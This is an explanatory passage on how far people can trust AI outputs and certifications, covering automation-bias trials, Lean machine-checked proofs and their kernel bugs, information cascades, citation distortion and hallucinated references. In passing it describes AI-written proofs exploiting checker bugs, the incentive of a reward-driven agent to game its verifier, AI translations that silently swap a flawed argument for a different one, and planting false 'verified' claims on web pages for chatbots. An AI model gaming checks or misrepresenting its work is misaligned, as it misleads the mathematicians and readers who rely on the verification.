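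The participants who saw a model's full reasoning accepted 76% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so about 42% of those they accepted were wrong. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, only about 4% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. Out of every 100 answers, they would accept about 3 wrong ones and reject about 23 right ones, so their main problem would be too little trust.

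They probably wouldn't behave the same way, however. People who rarely notice a system making errors may stop looking for them, or they may learn which kinds of question it handles badly. A 20-minute experiment that never reveals the right answers can't show which of these happens. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether people would stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree if the advice were usually correct.

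Trials in real clinics measure the overall effect of AI support. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readings found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard readings, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. These totals include any cases in which a radiologist made a mistake by trusting the system, so the system can be worth using even if it causes some automation bias.

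Doctors can also do worse by trusting a system too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An experiment in which the advice is nearly always wrong cannot show this effect.

Experiments that plant errors are most realistic when people outside the laboratory plant them too. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim can put it on a web page and call it verified. They will choose the questions and wording most likely to work, so a system's accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well it will resist such attempts.

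## What a machine-checked proof certifies

The note that misled the language models called its source "verified" but gave readers nothing they could test. In mathematics, people can now publish a claim with a proof detailed enough for a computer to check every step, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. No other certification guarantees as much about a claim, but this one covers less than people often assume.

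### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other mathematicians and leave out steps their readers can fill in, whereas a *formal proof* includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, nearly always by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A *proof assistant* is a program for writing and checking such proofs. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft.

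A Lean user first writes a *formal statement*, the claim in Lean's own language, and then supplies a proof. De Moura's slides use the example that 3 is odd, meaning that 3 = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. To prove it, the user has to name a suitable *k*. If the user offers 2, Lean computes that 2 × 2 + 1 is 5 and rejects the proof. If the user offers 1, Lean accepts it, whether the 1 came from a professor or a lucky guess.

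A longer proof is one large expression built out of smaller proofs, and fixed rules determine which proofs can be combined. For example, a proof that A implies B can be combined with a proof of A to give a proof of B, but not with a proof of C. A fairly small program called the *kernel* checks that every combination obeys the rules. The rest of Lean, including its tools for finding proofs automatically, only produces expressions for the kernel to check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the lecture notes *Lean*, consider this design a natural fit for AI. A language model that is often wrong can keep submitting proofs until one passes.

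Someone who relies on the kernel doesn't need evidence about the record and motives of whoever wrote the proof, as the patient did about the cardiologist. DeMillo and Lipton, computer scientists who have criticised formal verification since the 1970s, dispute this in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), where they list the AI system's hidden reasoning among the things a mathematician has to trust. But the kernel checks the finished proof, however the system arrived at it.

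Until recently, formal proofs were rare because people had to write them by hand. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI wrote in 11 days. Nobody will read 13 million lines, so people depend on the checking much more than they did when a person had written every line. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for both.

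In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its AI, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, writing on the Xena blog in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), listed four questions to ask before believing that such code shows a theorem to be correct:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
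4. Is the proof valid?

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. It says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy the equation when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives this attempt to state it in Lean:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But it looks right, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement.

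This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the statement and someone will eventually ask why. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a user correctly restricts the numbers to positive ones but also assumes that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *c*ⁿ is smaller than *a*ⁿ, so it can't equal *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ. The statement is now true and takes a few lines to prove. Lean will accept the proof, and the user may mistakenly announce a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

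*Lean Atlas* (2026) calls this failure *semantic hallucination*. The formal statement passes the checker, and may even have a complete proof, but it doesn't mean what the original statement meant. Common causes are missing or extra assumptions, mixed-up definitions, and Lean's conventions, such as defining 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) therefore advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI system writes all their proofs.

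Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume it does.

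The first question is easy when a statement is short and uses familiar definitions, but it can be very hard when the definitions are new. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, the total is 0. Euler had no definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took another century to produce one. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to make similar mistakes when they write definitions for open problems.

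Some formal statements are long enough for such mistakes to go unnoticed. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions in the theorem's formal statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

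This argument is reasonable, though it sounds circular. If a definition described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and no valid proof of it could exist. But the argument doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove. If one definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the list would cover everything and the proof would be trivial. Somebody still has to read the definitions, though they can look mainly for that kind of mistake.

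### Compiling the code and comparing the statements

When Lean compiles the code, it processes every file and builds the complete proof. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before announcing it. He put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in principle delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled.

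The third question differs from the first because a file can display the right statement and prove a different one, for example by giving a familiar name to a nonstandard definition. A file can also assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean lets users declare new axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

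A program called comparator checks for both problems. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, the user supplies two files. The challenge file contains the statement with a placeholder for the proof, and the solution file contains the supposed proof. The user also lists the axioms the proof may use, normally the three standard ones. Comparator then checks that the solution proves the statement in the challenge file and uses no other axioms. A person still has to read the challenge file, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

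### The false proof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof written in Lean with the help of AI. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a roughly week-old copy of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language. The disproof was invalid because it relied on a mistake in the official kernel.

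de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Any statement at all follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture as easily as disproved it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report. The kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated gap of its own, and the false proof had been constructed to pass through both.

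DeMillo and Lipton blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's failure. De Moura's account doesn't support this, since nanoda's mistake and the official kernel's were in different places and had different causes. The phrase fits another checker, lean4lean, much better, because it had the same bug as the official kernel after its author copied the kernel's method for that part.

Two unrelated bugs would rarely let the same false proof through by accident, but someone who knows about both can build a proof that exploits them. Someone had reported the gap in nanoda shortly before Kumar published. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests a third possibility, that AI models had just become good enough to find such bugs.

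### Whether a second checker is worth having

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, criticized Lean's approach in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published five days after the disproof appeared. Lean stores each proof as a huge object so that a second program can check it. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down. When Lean's kernel failed, the second program failed too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted.

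Paulson also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In systems such as Isabelle, users can build complicated kinds of definition from a few simple principles. The small kernel checks every step, so a mistake in building them can't produce a contradiction. Lean handles these definitions inside the kernel, where a programming mistake is far more serious. He admits that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind too, and that someone might find another at any time.

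De Moura answered part of this two days later. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug before the disproof appeared, so the current version would have rejected the proof. An OpenAI researcher then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. None of these mistakes had been used in a published false proof, so Paulson's remark about the historical record still stood. But nanoda's success is good evidence that a second checker can catch what the first one misses, since its author probably made different mistakes.

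Paulson's complaint about the size of Lean's kernel is harder to answer. The bug was in the kind of code he would have kept out, and Lean's developers have since begun simplifying the kernel. But stored proofs have been more useful than he expected, because people can check them without trusting any of Lean's own software.

### Checkers that come with a proof

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by checking the proof checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two new kernels they released in October. The first, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

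The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted as a true statement about sets, so it assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This closely resembles Roxanne using her fuel gauge to test itself, but her gauge would have passed however badly it worked, while a kernel with a bug will still reject most bad proofs. The check would be misleading only if the proof happened to depend on a bug in the official kernel.

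A correct checking method can still give a wrong result if Lean's *compiler*, the program that turns con-leche's code into instructions for the machine, contains a mistake. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, the second kernel con-ron, follows the same method. Rust's compiler is unlikely to contain the same mistake as Lean's.

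There are now many more checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test that ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Breitner also says he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Developers still have good reason to prepare for this, because an agent rewarded for passing the checker has an incentive to find the checker's bugs.

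### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean.

The first of Buzzard's questions was unusually easy to answer, because experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, which assigns a value to every complex number. According to Mathlib's statement, every number at which the function is zero has real part ½, except for −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the function is known to be zero. The statement also excludes 1, where the zeta function is infinite but must be given some value in Lean.

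In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded the checks as they finished. The table gives the November 20 times in UTC.

| Time | Result | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 modules compile without errors | Missing or broken parts |
| About 18:17 | The official kernel accepts every module when it checks them again | Code that avoided the kernel during compilation |
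| 19:05 | Nanoda accepts the complete proof | A bug found only in the official kernel |
| 21:19 | Con-leche accepts the complete proof | Programming mistakes in the other checkers |
| 21:19 | Con-leche's comparison tool matches the theorem to Mathlib's statement | A proof of something else |
| About 21:55 | Lean4lean accepts every module | Mistakes that the other checkers share |

Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. A modified copy could have changed the definition of the zeta function without changing the text of the theorem's statement.

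By the evening, the official kernel hadn't finished checking the exported proof, a single file of about 62 gigabytes, and comparator was still running. Five modules had exceeded lean4lean's time limit and passed only after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. The newer version of con-leche did support it.

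At 13:55 the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through Buzzard's questions one by one and certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported file. Comparator had confirmed the statement, and the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the proof. The checkers worked from the exported file, which contains no code that could interfere with them.

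Claude was involved in nearly every stage. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be worrying if con-leche or Sutherland's page were the only evidence, but Bailey's nanoda and the official kernel also accepted the proof, and many other people ran the checks themselves.

### What a reader still takes on trust

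The Riemann hypothesis is proved. Someone who believes this because of the certification, and hasn't run anything, still relies on the following:

1. Mathlib's statement, and the definitions it uses, mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The people who reported the checks ran them and described the results accurately.
3. The checkers, compilers and computers didn't all fail in ways that let the same false proof through.
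4. The logic that Lean uses is free of contradictions.

The first point needs human judgment, because no checker can compare a formal statement with what people have in mind. A mismatch is unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is one line, many experts have read it, and Mathlib contains proofs that its zeta function has the expected properties, such as Euler's value of π²/6 at 2. Trust in a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups would depend much more on this judgment.

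Readers can replace the second with their own check. According to Sutherland, anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can rerun the official comparison without compiling the proof. Con-leche needs about half as much memory and took under four minutes on a large machine. Most readers have no such machine, but they know a false claim would be easy to expose.

DeMillo and Lipton argue the third point most forcefully. They cite the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that inspecting a program's code isn't enough to trust it, because the tools that compile and run the code could be corrupt. Every check therefore relies on earlier software that somebody has to trust. They are right about this, and some doubt always remains. But it doesn't make every checked proof a "dogmatic assertion", as they conclude. A false proof would survive here only if programs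 written by different people in different languages all went wrong at the same place and in the same direction. Human refereeing also relies on something nobody has fully inspected, the referee's brain, and referees miss mistakes quite often.

The fourth point applies almost as much to ordinary mathematics. Hales cites work by Benjamin Werner showing that the kind of logic Lean uses can be translated into standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. If standard set theory turned out to be contradictory, the proofs in mathematics journals would be in doubt too.

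### Whether accepting a certificate is an appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has checked, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes's method of accepting nothing until one is entirely convinced of it. The method is too strict for most of life, but mathematicians can often follow it because they don't depend on observing the world. By this standard, Friedman doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

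Friedman gives a good example of what people gain by doubting for themselves. A straight line can cross a circle at most twice. If you doubt this and try to picture a line that crosses three times, the attempt will convince you that it can't be done, and you will understand circles a little better. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean can take the skeptic's role, but a reader who learns only that a proof passed Lean's check gains none of the understanding that comes from doubting it themselves.

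Friedman is right that most people who accept a Lean certificate are deferring, but his standard for knowledge is very demanding. Mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they haven't read, just as the physicists Hardwig describes used their colleagues' numbers. If relying on theorems this way doesn't count as knowledge, mathematicians know much less than they think, and Lean has done little to change that. Deference to a certificate also differs from most appeals to authority, because the proof is public and anyone can repeat the check without permission.

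Philosophers had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map if no two neighbouring regions may match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took over a month. No person could check the whole proof by hand. Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* describes the dispute that followed, in which Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematics had become partly an experimental science, because belief in the theorem now depended on evidence that carefully written programs are reliable.

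Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998. He compared the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may remember having proved an earlier step and carry on, without first testing their memory or adding a premise that it is reliable. They are entitled to rely on it unless they have a reason not to. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because they understood its method and it did what they would have done themselves, only faster.

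He excluded the case of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. The genius's track record might justify believing them, but it would be the same kind of evidence we have that a thermometer is reliable. Duede and Davey compare language models to this genius. They argue that if a model's proof passes a checker whose method people understand, people can know the theorem by reasoning alone, even though the model is opaque and the proof is too long to read.

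The phrase "by reasoning alone" is open to doubt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge once thought that a person could be justified in believing someone's testimony without depending on experience at all. He later decided that this was a large mistake, and by 2013 he held that hearing or reading the words always adds at least a little dependence on the senses. The same seems to apply to reading a computer's output. But it also applies to reading one's own notes, so it doesn't put computer proofs in a worse position than long handwritten ones.

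The more useful part of Burge's argument is the condition that one has no reason for doubt. The Collatz episode gave everyone a reason to doubt at least those proofs that an AI had written and only older checkers had accepted. People then needed evidence that the checkers worked, much as Tymoczko had said, and the new kernels and public tests provided it.

Burge's argument also applies only to people who understand what the checker does. Breitner can see the official kernel as a fast and tireless version of his own reasoning. Someone who has only heard that Lean accepted a proof is relying on people like Breitner, so Friedman's description fits that person better.

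### What an unread proof is good for

DeMillo and Lipton's last objection would remain even if every checker were perfect. They say that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. A good proof gives other mathematicians ideas they can use on different problems, and even a wrong proof is sometimes useful because someone learns from the mistake. They conclude that an unreadable proof has effectively no use and "fails to function as a proof at all".

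The objection is fair about understanding, and the Lean community seems to agree, since it ended its statement by looking forward to work that explains the ideas in Alpöge's proof. But the single bit is very useful to anyone who needs the answer. Mathematicians have proved many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those results now hold without the "if". DeMillo and Lipton reply correctly that such results were already valid, but nobody knew whether their conclusions were true. The bit would also have been useful for three OpenAI papers that had no Lean code and have since been retracted because of a sign error.

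### The written proof beside the Lean code

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean's check of a theorem doesn't necessarily extend to the written paper that comes with it. Most people who want to understand the theorem will read the paper, and they may assume that Lean has checked it too.

Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They gave ChatGPT a written proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to put that argument into Lean. The factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Lean has verified the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

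This happens because the AI system uses the written proof only as a guide for writing a Lean proof, which it revises until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process tests whether the reasoning is still the same. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing it. DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that a formal proof corresponds to a written one only if it represents the same theorem and follows the same steps. ChatGPT's translation represented the same theorem but didn't follow the same steps.

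Similar gaps appear in important work. OpenAI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and Lean has checked the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the written paper with the Lean code. One lemma, a smaller result used in the proof, specifies how smooth one function must be to control another. It requires four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean code, so Lean has checked a weaker result than the paper claims. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

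They say that Lean doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's written proof is right, and that the proof needs the same peer review as any other paper. They don't claim it is wrong. They also prove that no program could translate every possible mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities can be arbitrarily hard. This doesn't prevent someone from comparing one lemma with its Lean version, which they did themselves and found delicate and very slow.

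Correct formal proofs may often come with faulty written ones. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports on a mathematics contest in which people judged both the written proofs and the code. In 53% of solutions, the formal verification was correct but the written proof was incomplete or had major problems, while in 29% both were correct. Contest entries aren't typical of published papers, but these results give little reason to assume that a checked theorem comes with a sound explanation.

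The gap doesn't matter to someone who only wants to use the main theorem, but it does matter to a mathematician who builds on the Navier–Stokes paper's lemma with four derivatives, believing that "the paper was checked in Lean". They should either use the Lean version, which has five, or check the paper's argument for four.

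## How an accepted error persists

Most fields have nothing like Lean's kernel to reject a false claim, and an error that a whole profession accepts can last for decades. Honest people can keep it going without a corrupt authority, and in some cases each of them is behaving reasonably.

### Following the people who went first

Suppose doctors choose in turn between two treatments, one of which is better. Each doctor has private evidence, such as how a few of their own patients did, that points to the better treatment 70% of the time. The doctors can see what their predecessors chose, but not why. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that people in such a line soon start to ignore their own evidence, and that each is right to do so. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

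The first doctor has only private evidence and follows it. The second doctor can infer the first one's evidence from this choice. If the second doctor's own evidence agrees, the second doctor chooses the same treatment. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second doctor tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two doctors both choose A. The first choice multiplies the odds on A by 7/3. The second multiplies them by only about 1.3, because it may have come from a coin toss. After a colleague chooses A, the second doctor will choose A 85% of the time if A is better and 65% of the time if it isn't. If the third doctor's evidence favours B, it divides the odds by 7/3, which leaves them at about 1.3 to 1 in favour of A. So the third doctor should choose A whichever option their own evidence favours. The fourth doctor knows this, so they learn nothing from the third choice and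 are in the same position as the third doctor, as is everyone who follows. But if the first two doctors choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third doctor is in the same position as the first.

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.85 | 59.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.65 | 19.5% |
| One of each | the remainder | 21% |

A split only postpones the outcome, so the chance that the line ends in a wrong cascade is:

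0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.247

A long line of doctors will therefore settle on the worse treatment about 25% of the time, only slightly less often than the 30% for one doctor alone. Eleven doctors who pooled their evidence and went with the majority would be wrong only 8% of the time, and 101 doctors less than once in 10,000. The profession has enough evidence to get the answer right, but nobody sees most of it. A patient who learns that 1,000 doctors in such a line all prescribe A should be only about 75% confident that A is better.

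The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. Participants took turns guessing aloud which of two urns the experimenters were using. Before guessing, each privately saw one ball, which indicated the right urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they could have. Hung and Plott replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and also saw substantial cascades when they rewarded participants for conforming to one another's reports, as many professions do.

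However, people may follow one another less than the theory predicts. In another experiment, Huck and Oechssler (1999, *Informational cascades in the laboratory*) found that following one's own signal explained people's choices much better than Bayesian reasoning did. Yaniv's students likewise gave too little weight to each other's dates. Underweighting others' judgments makes individuals less accurate, but it lets later people learn from their evidence.

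In the laboratory, the experimenters exposed a wrong cascade by announcing at the end of the round which urn had been used. Outside it, someone has to bring in better evidence, though it needn't be much better. The matching choices in a cascade, however many there are, put the odds at only about 3 to 1. A doctor with a test that is right 90% of the time, which multiplies the odds by 9, should trust the test over any number of colleagues in a cascade.

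### Citing a claim until it becomes a fact

Doctors in a cascade never show one another their evidence. Scientists are supposed to cite theirs, but few readers trace the citations back to the original evidence.

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease. Many specialists came to believe that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) collected every English-language paper in PubMed that addressed this claim. He found 242 papers and 675 citations between them.

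Greenberg compared ten papers that reported data on the question. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim and received 94% of the citations. The six that weakened or refuted it received 6%. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Another two came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and reported some of the same molecules in other muscle diseases, so the neglect depended on a paper's results rather than on who had reported them.

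Authors also cited papers for things they didn't show. One team found neither beta amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and found only a few fibres containing either in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation. Twenty-seven papers stated or suggested that beta amyloid builds up before other damage appears. Nine of their 37 citations for this were to papers that didn't address the order of events. Others were to papers that had offered it only as a hypothesis, which the citing authors reported as fact.

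Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of chains running from one supportive citation to the next grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Chains multiply in any growing literature, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they create 40 two-step chains without adding any data. It is more worrying that about 95% of the chains ran through four reviews by a single research group, and that no review mentioned the critical data. Greenberg suggests that many authors didn't know those data existed.

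He also suggests that authors gain by joining in, since funders want a strong hypothesis based on the published literature. He obtained nine successful grant proposals that relied on the claim, and eight of them contained selective or misleading citations.

Exposing this took a great deal of reading. Greenberg extracted every statement of the claim and traced the citations given for it, and a colleague checked his work on 17% of the papers, including all those with data. He did no experiments, so he hasn't shown that the claim is false, only that specialists' confidence in it rested on much less evidence than they thought. When he simulated a literature in which supportive papers also cited the critical data, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. He was not sure the belief would collapse once people knew this. In theory cascades are fragile, but contradicted claims in medicine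 can persist.

### Counting chromosomes until there were 48

Greenberg could go back to the original data, but this is much less useful when the people who collected it already knew what they were supposed to find.

Human cells normally contain 46 chromosomes, but from the 1920s until 1956 biologists taught that there were 48. The American zoologist Theophilus Painter studied human testicular tissue in the early 1920s, when chromosomes usually looked dark, clumped and overlapping under the microscope. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* (Balderman and Lichtman, 2011) reports that he first thought the number was probably 46 or 48, and noted that his clearest cells showed only 46. He settled on 48. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) reports that at least 40 studies confirmed this figure over the next 33 years.

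Those 40 confirmations were much weaker evidence than 40 independent counts. Preparing a cell for the microscope often damages it and scatters some of its chromosomes, so scientists have to decide which cells to leave out of the count. A scientist who already believes the answer is 48 can easily take a cell with 46 for a damaged one and look for a better example. If they keep looking until they find 48, they will report 48 whatever the true number is. Their report is then no better as evidence than Roxanne's perfect record for her fuel gauge.

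The error persisted for a time after methods improved. In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu reported his accidental discovery that a dilute salt solution spreads the chromosomes apart. He still counted 48 in all four skin cells he examined and in 91 of 124 spleen cells, and found 46 in only 11. In 1955 Eva Hansen-Melander and two colleagues repeatedly counted 46 in human liver cells, but suspended their study because they couldn't find the two they thought were missing.

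Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, shortened Hsu's salt treatment to a minute or two so that it blurred the chromosomes less. They also added colchicine, a drug that gave them many more dividing cells. They counted the chromosomes in 265 lung cells from four embryos and found 46 in all but four of the cells. They wrote that they were surprised, and Levan had previously believed the number was 48. They also thought that an excellent photograph by Hsu, already published in a book, looked more like 46 than 48.

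Like everyone before them, Tjio and Levan had to judge which cells to count, and they too left out damaged cells with low counts. But the cells they kept gave almost exactly the same count every time, and it wasn't the one they expected. Their technique was probably necessary, as Ferguson-Smith suggests. But Hsu's photograph and the abandoned liver study show that expectation also helped the error persist, because people saw 46 chromosomes and explained the count away.

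### References to papers that nobody wrote

Researchers who ask a chatbot for sources sometimes get references to papers that don't exist. If they accept these references as readily as the people in the film quiz accepted a chatbot's answers, the references end up in print, where other people and models find them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and one archive of journal articles. They looked for titles they couldn't find in any of several large databases. Databases miss some genuine works, so the researchers measured how often this happened before chatbots became common and counted only the excess. They estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

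A separate audit found far fewer fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues identified 4,046 in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published since the start of 2023. Part of the gap is due to method. Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and many invented references may lack one. The true total is therefore quite uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise. In Topaz's audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

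Neither team can determine how each invented reference came about. Besides AI, Topaz's team lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that produce fake research papers) as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence about AI's part in the rise, because they found more invented references in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing.

Peer review removes few untraceable references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints containing such references with the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the references were still there. The share of invented references that remained may be lower, since some of the untraceable works were probably real and the journals were right to keep the references to them.

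Once a journal prints an invented reference, Google Scholar may list it as a separate entry, and a careful reader who looks it up will then find it. Large audits have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as genuine if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so an invented paper that enough people have cited would pass their test.

At least one article that does not exist has been cited repeatedly. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) quotes Ben Williamson, an education researcher and journal editor, who saw that a paper submitted to his journal credited him with an article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". When he searched for the title, he found it again, listed with a co-author and a different journal. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) reports that a version of the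 reference had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar.

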